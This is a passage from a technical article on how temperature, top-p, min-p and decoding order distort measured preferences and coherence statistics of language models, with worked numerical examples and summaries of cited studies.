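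When a model has a position bias, truncation can erase a preference from the pooled share, because it acts on each order of the options separately. In the running example, the better option has a 1-logit lead and the label A adds 3 logits, so the gaps are 4 logits in one order and −2 in the other. Both exceed 0.97 in size, so at T = 0.7 and top-p 0.8 the model answers "A" every time in both orders. The better option's pooled share is then 50%, compared with 55% at T = 1 without truncation. Halving the difference between the two orders' log odds of answering "A" can't recover the lead either, because both log odds are infinite.

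### Recommended settings and the order of the steps

Some developers recommend settings in this range. Qwen's *Quickstart*, the documentation for Alibaba's Qwen3 models, recommends T = 0.7, top-p 0.8 and top-k 20 with reasoning off, the mode that single-letter experiments need. With reasoning on, it recommends T = 0.6, top-p 0.95 and top-k 20, and says the model's configuration file sets these values by default. It also warns that greedy decoding in reasoning mode can cause endless repetition. These recommendations may well be sensible for producing good text, but a researcher who overrides only the temperature may still be sampling with the file's top-p.

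Recommendations for the same model can also differ. In *Inconsistent parameters recommendation*, PhilippeEiffel, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, pointed out that the card for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gave two settings for reasoning tasks in non-thinking mode: T = 1 with top-p 0.95 and top-k 20, and T = 1 with top-p 1.0 and top-k 40. Qwen later revised the card's non-thinking recommendation to T = 0.7, top-p 0.80 and top-k 20. If temperature is applied before truncation, the first setting would remove the minority answer when the split is more uneven than 95/5, and the revised setting would remove it beyond 73/27. The second setting would never remove it, provided both labels were among the 40 most likely tokens. Two researchers could therefore each follow the developer's advice for this model and report very different preference strengths.

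*Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) lists a default temperature of 0.6 for Llama 3.1 8B, a default of 1.0 in the OpenAI and Anthropic API references, and a recommended 0.15 on Mistral's model cards. At 0.15, a model that splits 70/30 between two answers at temperature 1 gives the preferred answer 99.6% of the time, even before truncation.

The order of the steps depends on the software. vLLM, a program for serving open models, applies temperature first, then min-p, then top-k and top-p, and then draws. Nguyen and colleagues describe the same order for min-p in Hugging Face Transformers, a widely used library for running open models. llama.cpp, a program popular for running models on personal computers, applies top-k, top-p and min-p before temperature by default, according to the Debian manual page for its server, *llama-server*. The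 default values are T = 0.8, top-k 40, top-p 0.95 and min-p 0.05, so a researcher who keeps them loses the minority answer when the split is more lopsided than 95/5. A 94/6 split survives the truncation, and the temperature then widens it to about 97/3.

The same temperature and top-p can therefore give different choice shares in different programs. With T = 0.7 and top-p 0.8, a model that splits 78/22 between two options will always choose the majority option in vLLM, but in llama.cpp, with the other truncation rules off, it will choose the minority option about 14% of the time. A paper that reports temperature and top-p without naming the software has not fully specified its decoding setting.

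vLLM also offers a way around the problem. The log-probabilities it returns by default come from the logits before temperature and truncation, so a researcher can sample with any setting and still recover the original gap. This depends on the version and the options. A comment in the code notes that an older version of the sampler returned log-probabilities computed after temperature scaling, and a user can still request processed values in the current one.

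### What a zero does to a fitted utility

Suppose the model prefers x to y 75/25, a gap of 1.10 logits, and truncation turns this into twenty answers for x and none for y. The Bradley-Terry model chooses the gap g that makes the observed answers most likely. With n unanimous answers, the log-likelihood is

ln L(g) = −n ln (1 + e^(−g))

For n = 20, this is −5.75 at the true gap of 1.10, −0.13 at a gap of 5 and −0.0009 at a gap of 10. It keeps rising towards zero as the gap grows, so no finite gap fits best. Statisticians call this complete separation, because the data divide perfectly into wins for one side and losses for the other.

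Software still reports a number, usually because the fit includes a regulariser, a penalty that discourages extreme values. Subtracting (λ/2)g² from the log-likelihood, for example, gives a finite answer where

n / (1 + e^g) = λ g

With twenty unanimous answers, the estimated gap is 2.1 with a penalty of λ = 1, 3.9 with λ = 0.1 and 5.8 with λ = 0.01. The answers are the same in all three fits, so how strong the preference looks depends on the penalty the analyst chose. Without a penalty, it depends on when the fitting program stops.

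Fitting many options together helps, but a Bradley-Terry fit has no finite solution if the options divide into two groups and one group wins every answer against the other. Truncation makes this division more likely. At T = 0.7 and top-p 0.8, with temperature applied first, an option that leads all the others by at least 0.97 logits wins every answer, and its fitted utility has no upper limit. The same problem arises if every option above some point in the ranking leads every option below it by at least that much.

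Even when the fit is finite, it can be badly wrong. If three options are spaced 0.5 logits apart, the better option in each neighbouring pair wins 67% of the time at this setting, but the top option beats the bottom one 100% of the time because they are a full logit apart. With equal numbers of answers for each pair, this one unanimous pair raises the fitted spacing to 0.81 logits after correcting for temperature, about 60% more than the 0.5 it would be without truncation.

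An analyst who knows the decoding settings can treat a deleted minority as a lower bound on the logit gap. At T = 0.7 and top-p 0.8, a large unanimous sample means that the gap is probably at least 0.97 logits, but the data contain no information about how much larger it is. Such data are censored, and standard statistical methods can fit them. Truncation doesn't change nearly even splits, so analysts can also still estimate indifference points if they analyze each order of the options separately.

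### Zeros from small samples and zeros from truncation

Unanimous answers also occur without truncation. If a model gives an answer 5% of the time, ten draws will miss it 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power), twenty will miss it 36% of the time, and a hundred will miss it less than 1% of the time. These misses are ordinary sampling error, and collecting more answers fixes them.

When truncation removes the minority option, collecting more answers makes the estimate of preference strength worse, because each one adds to the evidence for a false conclusion. A common correction for unanimous data adds half an answer to each side. For the 75/25 preference above, where the true gap is 1.10 logits, this correction gives an estimate of 3.7 logits from twenty answers and 8.3 from two thousand.

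Confidence intervals don't show that truncation has removed an answer either. If none of a thousand sampled answers is B, the usual 95% upper limit on B's probability is about 0.3%. That limit is correct for the truncated distribution, but at T = 0.7 and top-p 0.8, the model may give B a probability of 27% before temperature scaling and truncation.

A researcher who finds many unanimous pairs can test for truncation by repeating some of them with top-p at 1, min-p at 0 and top-k off. If minority answers reappear at roughly the rate expected from the temperature alone, truncation had removed them. The test assumes that the system applies these settings, but a hosted service may add its own limits. If the model's weights are public, the researcher can determine whether truncation was the cause by reading the logits directly.

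### What truncation is good for

Truncation is meant to keep a model from sampling the many wrong tokens in its vocabulary. Holtzman and colleagues found that sampling from GPT-2's full distribution gave incoherent text. They attribute this to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens, each improbable but together common enough to matter. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) prove in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero true probability, meaning that it could occur in the language the model was trained to imitate.

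The problem grows quickly with temperature. Suppose A leads B by 1 logit, and 128,000 bad tokens each have a logit 15 below A's. At T = 1, A and B together have 97% of the probability. At T = 2 they have only 2%, because each bad token has become nearly two thousand times more likely relative to A. Min-p with a fraction of 0.1 removes all the bad tokens and leaves A and B at 62/38, the split the temperature formula predicts. Top-p 0.9 barely helps, because it has to keep 90% of the probability, and nearly all of that is on bad tokens.

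Nguyen and colleagues found a similar pattern with Mistral 7B on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. At T = 2, accuracy was 5.8% without truncation, 6.5% with top-p and 26.3% with min-p. Random guessing among the four options would score 25%, so min-p's advantage at this temperature may come largely from the model giving valid answers more often, rather than from choosing the right ones. That would still be useful for measuring preferences, since any valid answer can be counted.

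La Rosa tested whether truncation also helps at ordinary temperatures. He ran thirteen open-weight models with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters on grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K) and ten-option questions (MMLU-Pro), at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. He also ran ten of the models with greedy decoding and six truncation settings, including top-p and min-p in both orders. Each task had 50 questions, repeated three times for each sampled setting, and the models reasoned in writing before answering.

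Six of the thirteen models lost between 17 and 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro when the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, while the other seven lost at most 10. The six models lost accuracy because they wrote until they hit the length limit or never stated an answer, not because they gave more wrong answers. Truncation recovered much of this loss. For Llama 3.1 8B at T = 1.3, accuracy rose from 7% to 16% with top-p 0.95, 27% with top-k 40 and 40% with min-p 0.05, compared with 48% at T = 0.7 without truncation. Applying top-p before temperature rather than after it gave 38%.

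Truncation made little difference to accuracy at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0 for the six models that stayed accurate and were included in the full comparison. The largest gain was 3.3 percentage points, with an upper confidence bound of 9. With only 50 questions per task, a modest benefit remains possible. Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU-Pro accuracy, however, had already fallen at T = 1, and min-p raised it by about 11 points.

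The study measured accuracy, so it has no direct evidence on minority answers, but its results weaken the case for truncating in preference experiments. The models wrote a median of 398 tokens per MMLU-Pro answer at T = 0.7, and one bad token early on can ruin the rest of the answer. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being bad, a 400-token answer has a 33% chance of containing at least one bad token. A single-letter answer has only a 0.1% chance of being bad, and the researcher can discard it if it is. Truncation therefore prevents few errors in single-letter answers, while the settings that Qwen recommends for non-thinking mode can delete an answer that the model would otherwise give more than a quarter of the time.

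The theoretical argument for truncation is also weak in a forced choice, because A and B are both legitimate replies and neither needs to be removed as an error. A 3% probability on B may reflect imperfect training rather than a real inclination to choose B, but top-p doesn't distinguish between these cases, and a researcher measuring the model's choice distribution wants to know about the 3% in either case.

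A better way to remove invalid tokens is to allow only the answer labels. vLLM accepts a list of permitted tokens and removes all others before it applies temperature, and llama.cpp can restrict output with a formal grammar. Both keep A and B even when one is much more likely than the other. Top-p and min-p must also be off, because restricting the vocabulary raises A's share and can push it over the top-p threshold, which removes B. If a model has to reason before answering and tends to become incoherent at the chosen temperature, truncation may be worth using on the reasoning. The researcher can still turn it off for the final letter, or read the untruncated log-probabilities for that letter, but truncation will already have affected which arguments the model wrote.

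## When the setting changes which option looks preferred

For a single prompt with one-token answers, dividing the logits by a temperature never changes which of two options is more likely. But most preference studies average over several wordings or both orders of the options, let the model answer in a sentence or reason first, or ask for a rating instead of a choice. In these studies, temperature can change the apparent strength of a preference in ways the rescaling formula doesn't predict, and sometimes it changes which option appears preferred.

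### Averaging over several wordings

Suppose a researcher asks a model to choose between X and Y in three different wordings. The logit gaps in favor of X are +4, −1 and −1, so the first wording strongly favors X and the other two mildly favor Y. The share of answers going to X is then:

| Temperature | First wording | Each of the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 100% | 0% | 33% |
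| 0.5 | 99.97% | 12% | 41% |
| 1 | 98% | 27% | 51% |
| 2 | 88% | 38% | 55% |

Y looks preferred at T = 0.5 and X at T = 2, with the apparent preference switching at about T = 0.94. Within each wording, the favorite does not change with temperature.

The reversal happens because a share can't exceed 100%. At low temperatures, a gap of 4 logits produces a share only slightly larger than a gap of 1 does, so each wording counts as roughly one vote and Y wins two to one. At high temperatures, every share is near 50% and differs from it by roughly the gap divided by 4T, so the average share follows the average gap, which is +0.67 and favors X.

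Truncation moves the result closer to a count of how many wordings favour each option. At T = 0.7 and top-p 0.8, with temperature applied first, any gap above 0.97 logits produces unanimous answers. The gaps for all three wordings exceed that, so X gets 33%, the same as under greedy decoding. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the pooled answers has the same problem, because it treats them as if they all came from one prompt.

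With enough answers, a researcher can remove the effect of temperature by multiplying each wording's log odds by T and then averaging, which gives +0.67 at every temperature. But if the +4 comes from a quirk of one phrasing, the two-to-one majority is probably a better summary than the average. If the researcher reports the three gaps separately, there is no need to choose between the two, and readers can see that the preference depends on the wording.

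Reversals of this kind require prompt wordings that favor different options, and it's unclear how often temperature produces one. *BiasBusters* (2025), a study of how models choose between interchangeable software tools, found that rewording a prompt could drastically change how often models chose each tool. But GPT-3.5's overall pattern of choices stayed similar across the four temperatures tested, and higher temperatures only softened its most extreme preferences.

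### Position bias hides preferences at low temperatures

An earlier example showed that pooling both orders of a question can make a preference look weaker at low temperatures. With a true lead of 0.5 logits and a 2-logit bias towards the label A, the preference disappears entirely as the temperature approaches 0:

| Temperature | Share as option A | Share as option B | Pooled share | Share without the bias |
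|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 5% | 52% | 73% |
| 1 | 92% | 18% | 55% | 62% |
| 2 | 78% | 32% | 55% | 56% |

Correcting the pooled share for temperature doesn't help much. Multiplying its log odds by T gives an estimated lead of 0.04 logits at T = 0.5, 0.21 at T = 1 and 0.39 at T = 2, compared with a true lead of 0.5.

A constant bias can't push the better option's pooled share below 50%, but it can reverse the order of two preferences ranked by strength. Suppose a second pair has a lead of 1.5 logits and the same 2-logit bias, and a third has a lead of 0.5 logits and no bias. At T = 0.5, the pooled share is 63% for the second pair and 73% for the third, so the weaker preference looks stronger. At T = 1, the shares are 67% and 62%, which is the correct order. This situation is realistic because the size of the bias varies a lot between models and questions.

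Buchanan and Foster measured the bias by offering models two identical portfolios. Their results imply a bias towards one label of roughly 5 logits for Qwen 3 8B and 0.3 logits for Llama 3.1 8B. Given how strongly Qwen's logits respond to returns, its bias is equivalent to about 16 percentage points of expected return. Buchanan and Foster argue that the bias has no economic cost because it appears only when the portfolios are the same. This is hard to reconcile with their correction, which assumes the bias is equally strong in every pair.

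Hotel choices provide evidence that position can also override real differences between options. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) had 28 models choose between New York hotels that differed in price, star rating, review score and other attributes. It presented each of 3,600 tasks in two orders, using greedy decoding. Five models, which Kireyev calls position-locked, chose the first-listed hotel between 88% and 100% of the time. One of them was Llama 3.1 8B, which had only a mild bias when choosing between identical portfolios.

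To check whether greedy decoding had caused the locks, Kireyev repeated the two-hotel tasks at T = 0.7. Four of the five models stayed locked:

| Model | First-listed hotel, greedy | First-listed hotel, T = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 100% | 99.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 92.6% | 91.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.3% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 97.8% | 52.2% |

Qwen3 0.6B's choices no longer followed the order, but they still depended little on the hotels. A logit model of its choices had a pseudo-R² (a measure of fit) of 0.03, compared with 0.11 and 0.28 for two language models that were not locked.

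Greedy decoding clearly didn't create the four persistent locks. The test is weaker evidence of how strong they are, because it also used top-p 0.95 and top-k 40. If the software applied temperature first, top-p removed the second hotel whenever the first was ahead by more than 2.06 logits. A model that would pick the second hotel one time in ten at T = 1 would therefore look completely locked. Kireyev concludes that sampling recovers no usable preferences from these models. That seems right for this setting, but all five models have public weights, so reading their logits with the hotels in both orders might recover some.

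The two unlocked models in the same test responded differently to the change in temperature. Sampling adds noise, which should shrink a fitted coefficient. Qwen3 4B's price coefficient shrank slightly, from −1.59 to −1.42, but Gemma3 4B's grew in magnitude, from −1.33 to −2.51. A position bias that is much stronger on some tasks than on others could explain the increase. Greedy decoding would hide the effect of price wherever the bias determines the choice, and sampling would reveal some of it. Kireyev attributes the change to scale rather than to what the model values, but the check includes only price coefficients, and one coefficient isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

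### Keeping only the consistent answers

Some researchers discard answers that follow an option's position rather than its content. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalyzed an experiment in which five models chose between human-written and model-written descriptions of products, research papers and films. Each pair appeared once in each order. Llama 3.1 70B picked its own product descriptions over human ones in 63% of trials, but picked other models' descriptions about 83% of the time. The model therefore appeared to be biased against its own writing.

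Position bias accounts for nearly all of this. Llama chose by position for 72% of the items with its own descriptions and 26% of the others, which pulled the share for its own descriptions closer to 50%. Among items where it chose the same text in both orders, the 20-point deficit became a 2-point lead. Across the 27 runs with position records, the share of items decided by position ranged from 8% to 84%.

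Discarding inconsistent answers has a side effect, though. Let g be an option's true lead and b the bias. The odds that the model picks this option in both orders, as opposed to picking its rival in both, are

exp[(g + b)/T] × exp[(g − b)/T] = exp(2g/T)

The bias cancels exactly, but the log odds double, as if the researcher had halved the temperature. With a lead of 0.5 logits at T = 1, the consistent answers split 73/27 instead of 62/38. Halving the log odds gives the right figure for repeated answers to one pair, but only an approximate one for totals over many different items, like Żatuchin's.

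The filter also discards answers that position did not influence. An indifferent model with no position bias, sampled once in each order, has a 50% chance of picking the same slot both times. Żatuchin recommends recording the position in every trial and modeling the bias, which keeps all the data.

### When different words lead to the same choice

Suppose a model decides whether to accept a job offer, and its reply can open with "Accept" (probability 0.40), "Decline" (0.32) or "Reject" (0.28). The last two mean the same thing, so the model refuses the job 60% of the time at T = 1. Temperature and truncation act on the three words separately:

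| Setting | Accepts | Refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% |
| T = 0.2 | 67% | 33% |
| T = 0.5 | 47% | 53% |
| T = 1 | 40% | 60% |
| T = 2 | 37% | 63% |
| T = 1, top-p 0.7 | 56% | 44% |

With greedy decoding, the model always accepts, because "Accept" is the most likely single word. Top-p 0.7 keeps "Accept" and "Decline", whose combined probability is 0.72, and removes "Reject". Acceptance therefore rises from 40% to 56% (0.40/0.72).

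Lowering the temperature to get more consistent preferences can also make the decision less predictable. The decision that is more common at T = 1 falls from 60% of answers there to 50% at about T = 0.41, and acceptance is more common at lower temperatures. The choice of word becomes more predictable throughout, but the decision becomes more random until about T = 0.41.

The usual temperature correction fails here too. Acceptance at T = 0.5 is 47%, and multiplying the log odds by 0.5 gives 48% instead of the true 40%. To correct the estimate, the researcher would need the probability of each opening separately. In a single-token experiment, restricting the model to the labels A and B avoids the problem because each choice then has only one label.

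### Cooling tokens and cooling whole answers

With longer answers, cooling each token also differs from cooling the complete text. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) study the second operation, which raises the probability of every complete text to a power α and then rescales. They call the result the power distribution and prove that it differs from what sampling each token at T = 1/α produces, although many people assume the two are the same.

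The proof compares how much weight each method gives to a possible next token. Many complete texts can follow from that token, each with its own probability p:

- cooling each token gives a weight of (Σ p)^α
- cooling whole texts gives a weight of Σ (p^α)

Lowering the temperature token by token weights each token by the total probability of its continuations, regardless of whether that total comes from one likely text or many unlikely ones. Lowering the temperature over whole texts favors tokens that lead to a few likely texts.

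Karan and Du illustrate this with two-letter texts made of "a" and "b", where each letter is a token. The text "ab" has a probability of 0.40, "ba" and "bb" have 0.25 each, and "aa" has zero. These add up to 0.9, but that doesn't affect the comparison. With α = 2, whole-text cooling gives "a" a weight of 0.40² = 0.16 as the opening letter and "b" a weight of 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125, so "a" is ahead. Token cooling gives "b" a weight of 0.50² = 0.25 and "a" 0.40² = 0.16, so "b" is ahead. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) has a similar example, in which answers that open with an uncertain token get 21% of the probability under whole-text cooling and 31% under token cooling.

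For preferences there is a third possibility, which is to cool the choice itself. Suppose "Accept" always leads to the same sentence, while "Decline" and "Reject" can each continue in two equally likely ways. Cooling to T = 0.5, or α = 2, gives three different answers:

| What is cooled | Accepts |
|---|---|
| Nothing (T = 1) | 40% |
| Each token | 47% |
| Each complete text | 64% |
| The choice, adding up all texts with the same meaning | 31% |

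Whole-text cooling makes acceptance the favorite only because the model has fewer ways to phrase it. Cooling the choice is the only method guaranteed to keep the same option ahead, and it is the one the rescaling formula describes. No decoder setting cools the choice for free-text answers, but a researcher can collect answers at T = 1, sort them by meaning and apply the formula to each group's share of the answers.

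Karan and Du developed whole-text cooling to improve accuracy on mathematics, coding and science questions, where it nearly matched and sometimes beat reinforcement learning. Those results are a good reason to use it for finding correct answers, but not for measuring preferences. It is also hard to do exactly, since *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) finds that existing samplers don't accurately reproduce the power distribution with a realistic amount of computation.

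### Reasoning before the choice

When a model reasons before choosing, its overall probability of answering A is an average over all the reasoning it might write:

P(A) = Σ_r P(r) P(A | r)

Here r is one complete piece of reasoning. Temperature changes both factors, and the first is a product of hundreds or thousands of token probabilities.

The probability of the final letter given the reasoning is often close to 0 or 1, because the reasoning has already settled the answer. Suppose 60% of reasoning texts lead to A with 99% probability and the rest lead to B with 99% probability. The model then chooses A 59.8% of the time, which corresponds to an overall gap of 0.4 logits. If a researcher generates one reasoning text and reads the logits of the final letter, the gap will be 4.6 logits toward A or B, depending on the text. Cooling only the final letter to T = 0.5 moves A's share from 59.8%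 to just 60.0%, because nearly all the uncertainty is in the reasoning.

Evidence from mathematics problems is consistent with this. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) measured models' confidence in an answer at each step of their reasoning and found that it was usually either very low or very high. In most cases, a single sentence took the model from no settled answer to its final one. That sentence often came 13–23% of the way through the reasoning for Gemma 4 26B, and 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b. Preferences may settle differently because they have no correct answer to discover. If they do settle this way, temperature matters mainly by affecting which decisive sentence the model writes, and the job-offer example shows that lowering it can shift this in either direction.

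Reasoning can also change what a model appears to value. In PriceBench, Kireyev had five models write out their reasoning before booking, again with greedy decoding. Willingness to pay here means the extra dollars per night for one more point of guest review score, at a reference price of $250:

| Model | Willingness to pay, direct answer | After reasoning | Price coefficient, direct answer | After reasoning |
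|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 Mini | $1,020 | $147 | −0.80 | −1.73 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | $462 | $281 | −2.57 | −3.73 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | $212 | $176 | −4.34 | −3.52 |
| Qwen3 4B | $128 | $56 | −1.56 | −1.99 |
| Gemma2 9B | $70 | $37 | −5.56 | −2.01 |

Willingness to pay fell in all five models, although the drop for GPT-5.4 Mini is within the margin of error. Willingness to pay is a ratio of two coefficients, so a change in temperature alone would not have changed it. The price coefficients moved in different directions across the models, so reasoning didn't just make the models more decisive. Phi-4 Mini went from the highest willingness to pay to the third highest.

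Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, also found that answer length matters. They inferred the values of five model families from short decisions about everyday dilemmas, and again from long answers in which the models listed 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with the values they preferred most. The two sets of values correlated only weakly. Part of the mismatch may arise because choosing an action is a different task from ordering arguments.

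To study preferences after reasoning, a researcher should therefore generate new reasoning for every answer and count how often each option is the final choice. The resulting shares apply only to the temperature and truncation used for the reasoning, and they should not be combined with shares from direct answers, which are a different quantity.

### Averages on a rating scale

Instead of asking for a choice, a researcher can ask a model to rate each option from 1 to 5 and compare the averages. Temperature moves these averages even when each rating is a single token. Suppose a model rates two policies with the following probabilities at T = 1:

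| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy X | 5% | 5% | 20% | 60% | 10% |
| Policy Y | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% | 40% |

To get the average for Policy Y at T = 0.5, square each probability. The first four become 0.0225 and the last becomes 0.16, for a total of 0.25. After dividing by that total, a rating of 5 has a probability of 64% and each of the others has 9%. The average is 0.64 × 5 + 0.09 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4), or 4.10. The same calculation at other temperatures gives:

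| Temperature | Policy X | Policy Y |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.5 | 3.90 | 4.10 |
| 1 | 3.65 | 3.50 |
| 2 | 3.37 | 3.22 |

Policy X has the higher average at T = 1, and Policy Y has the higher average at T = 0.5. Lowering the temperature moves each average towards the most likely rating, which is 5 for Policy Y even though the model gives it a lower rating 60% of the time. Raising it moves both averages towards 3, the middle of the scale.

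In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues used language models to simulate answers to the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. They gave the models short descriptions of people, based on real respondents' answers to other questions in the survey, and read the probability of each permitted answer. They then compared the predicted average answers for ten countries with the real ones. Lowering the temperature below 1, including to the 0.3 used in an earlier study, increased the error for every way of prompting they tried.

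The simulated answers were also less varied than the human ones. Raising the temperature would fix that but would move the averages, so Abels and colleagues add a correction:

q_k ∝ p_k^(1/T) exp(β r_k)

Here p_k is the original probability of answer k, r_k is its value on the scale, and β is chosen to keep the average at its T = 1 value. For Policy Y at T = 2, a β of about 0.13 brings the average back from 3.22 to 3.50. They corrected each question using a temperature fitted on all the others, and the corrected answers matched the human spread much more closely.

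The correction is designed to preserve the average at T = 1. That is sensible for the paper's purpose, but the paper measures success by agreement with human populations. Its results show that lowering the temperature discards information useful for predicting people's answers, but not that T = 1 reveals the model's own opinion.

Studies that use models to judge text also favor using the whole distribution of scores. *TrustJudge* (2025) points out that greedy decoding, which returns only the most likely score, can give two responses the same rating even when the model is nearly certain about one and unsure about the other. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), the probability-weighted average was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 cases.

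How far the averages move depends on how spread out the ratings are. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) found that temperature made little practical difference to its rating distributions, because many prompts produced nearly identical answers at every setting. In *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (2025), lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 left 90–96% of yes-or-no answers unchanged, depending on the language, and moved numeric scores by an average of 0.53 to 0.87 points. Some of that movement would also occur between two runs at the same temperature.

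The temperature that gives averages closest to human ones varies by model. *Modeling Subjectivity in Cognitive Appraisal with Language Models* (2025) compared models' ratings with people's. For Llama 3.1 8B, the error in the average rose from 0.90 at T = 0.25 to 1.13 at T = 1.25, but for Llama 3.3 70B it fell slightly, from 0.96 to 0.94.

Rating scales also have position bias, even under greedy decoding. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, shuffled the order of the five possible scores in the prompt, so an unbiased judge would have chosen each position 20% of the time. At a temperature of 0, Gemma 3 27B chose the score listed last 31% of the time and the one listed first 12% of the time when judging summaries, while GPT-OSS-20B favored the first. Reordering the scores changed which response scored highest for 15% to 41% of prompts. Averaging over a few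 random orders removed much of the resulting error for the strongly biased models, and the first three orders accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement.

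## How coherence statistics respond to the setting

Researchers use coherence statistics to test whether a model's choices fit one consistent ordering or utility function. They usually calculate these statistics from one choice share for each pair of options. Suppose each pair has a single logit gap, which rules out reversals caused by averaging over wordings, and the researcher knows the exact probabilities. Temperature then has no effect on statistics that use only which option leads or which of two preferences is stronger. Statistics that use the size of the shares change with temperature, even though the model's logits stay the same.

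| Statistic | What it uses | Effect of lowering T |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance (a clearly better option gets most of the answers) | Signs of the gaps | None |
| Majority transitivity, also called weak stochastic transitivity | Signs | None |
| Moderate and strong stochastic transitivity | Signs and order of the gaps | None |
| Transitivity with a fixed threshold, such as 75% | Size of the shares | Either direction |
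| Triangle inequality (a test for a mixture of rankings) | Size | Can turn a pass into a failure |
| Decisiveness (average share of the leading option) | Size | Rises |
| Repeat agreement | Size | Rises |
| Log-likelihood and pseudo-R² of a correct model | Size | Rise |
| Indices built on odds | Size | Fall, unless already perfect |

### Tests that use only signs and order

The formula for converting shares between temperatures preserves their order and leaves 50% unchanged, so a test that only compares shares with each other or with 50% gives the same result at every temperature.

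Suppose A gets at least half the answers against B, and B gets at least half against C. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, a study of worms choosing between odors, lists three standards for A's share against C:

- weak stochastic transitivity: at least 50%
- moderate stochastic transitivity: at least the smaller of the other two shares
- strong stochastic transitivity: at least the larger of the other two shares

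If A beats B 60% of the time at T = 1, B beats C 70% and A beats C 65%, the choices satisfy weak and moderate stochastic transitivity but not strong stochastic transitivity. At T = 0.5 the shares become 69%, 84% and 78%, and all three results stay the same.

A Bradley-Terry model always meets the strong standard, because its gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C. A violation of the strong standard in exact probabilities is therefore evidence against that model at any temperature. According to a review cited in *Boundedly rational expected utility theory*, people often violate the strong standard, but there is little evidence that they violate the weak one. According to the worm study, a drawback of such ordinal tests is that they ignore how large a preference is. A cycle of three 51/49 splits counts as much as a cycle of three 99/1 splits.

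Temperature also doesn't affect weak transitivity when shares are averaged over the two orders of a question. An option's average share is above 50% exactly when the two logit gaps in its favor have a positive sum, and dividing both gaps by T can't change the sign of that sum. Temperature can affect moderate and strong transitivity, because with position bias, changing T can change which of two averaged preferences looks stronger.

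Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, tested this with 20 open-weight models. The models chose between gambles such as a 7/24 chance of $5.00 and an 8/24 chance of $4.75. Five sets of five gambles, each in six formats, gave 30 tests per model. The researchers read the answer probabilities at ten temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0 and averaged them over the two orders of each pair.

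The number of tests that met the weak standard stayed stable across temperatures. With exact probabilities and two orders, this follows from the algebra, apart from rounding. Song and colleagues say they would expect stability from the least restrictive condition, but leniency isn't the reason for it. A change in this statistic therefore means something other than temperature has changed. For example, when the researchers gave twelve of the models a record of their ten most recent choices, still at T = 1, the average number of passes fell from 22.7 to 11.1 out of 30.

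A test fails if even one of its ten triads (sets of three options) is a cycle. At T = 1, only 5.5% of the triads (330 of 6,000) were cycles, but about a quarter of the tests failed.

Song and colleagues also tried versions of the transitivity test that replace 50% with 75% or 90%. Temperature does affect these versions, because it can move a preference across the threshold. As written in the paper, the 75% condition applies only when A beats B and B beats C at least 75% of the time. At a high enough temperature no pair reaches 75%, so no model could fail. Yet nearly all the reported counts are close to zero, and the two models with higher counts did worse as temperature rose. The scoring apparently also required the pairs to reach the threshold, so the test would partly measure decisiveness.

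Scores on these stricter tests were much higher before the researchers averaged results across the two orders. Position bias can explain this. If a model always picks the first-listed gamble and the gambles are always listed alphabetically, A beats B, B beats C and A beats C every time, which looks like a perfect ranking.

### Testing for a mixture of rankings

A majority cycle doesn't prove that anyone's preferences are circular. Suppose a person ranks three options A-B-C on a third of occasions, B-C-A on another third and C-A-B on the rest. Each ranking is transitive, but A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. *Transitivity of preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) makes this argument and shows that data from many experiments designed to produce intransitive choices are consistent with people switching between transitive rankings.

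In this example the three shares sum to exactly 2, which is the most that any mixture of rankings can produce:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

This is the triangle inequality, and it must hold in both directions around every triad. With up to five options, a mixture of rankings fits if and only if the data pass all these tests, as *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* explains. The mixture model is equivalent to a general random utility model, a result that *Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes* (2015) traces to Block and Marschak in 1960.

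Whether a model's choices satisfy the triangle inequality can depend on temperature. If a model at T = 1 picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each 60% of the time, the three shares sum to 1.8. This is below the limit of 2, so the choices pass. At T = 0.5 each share rises to 69.2%, the sum is 2.08 and the same model fails. The result changes at about T = 0.585, where each share reaches two-thirds, although the majority preferences form a cycle at every temperature.

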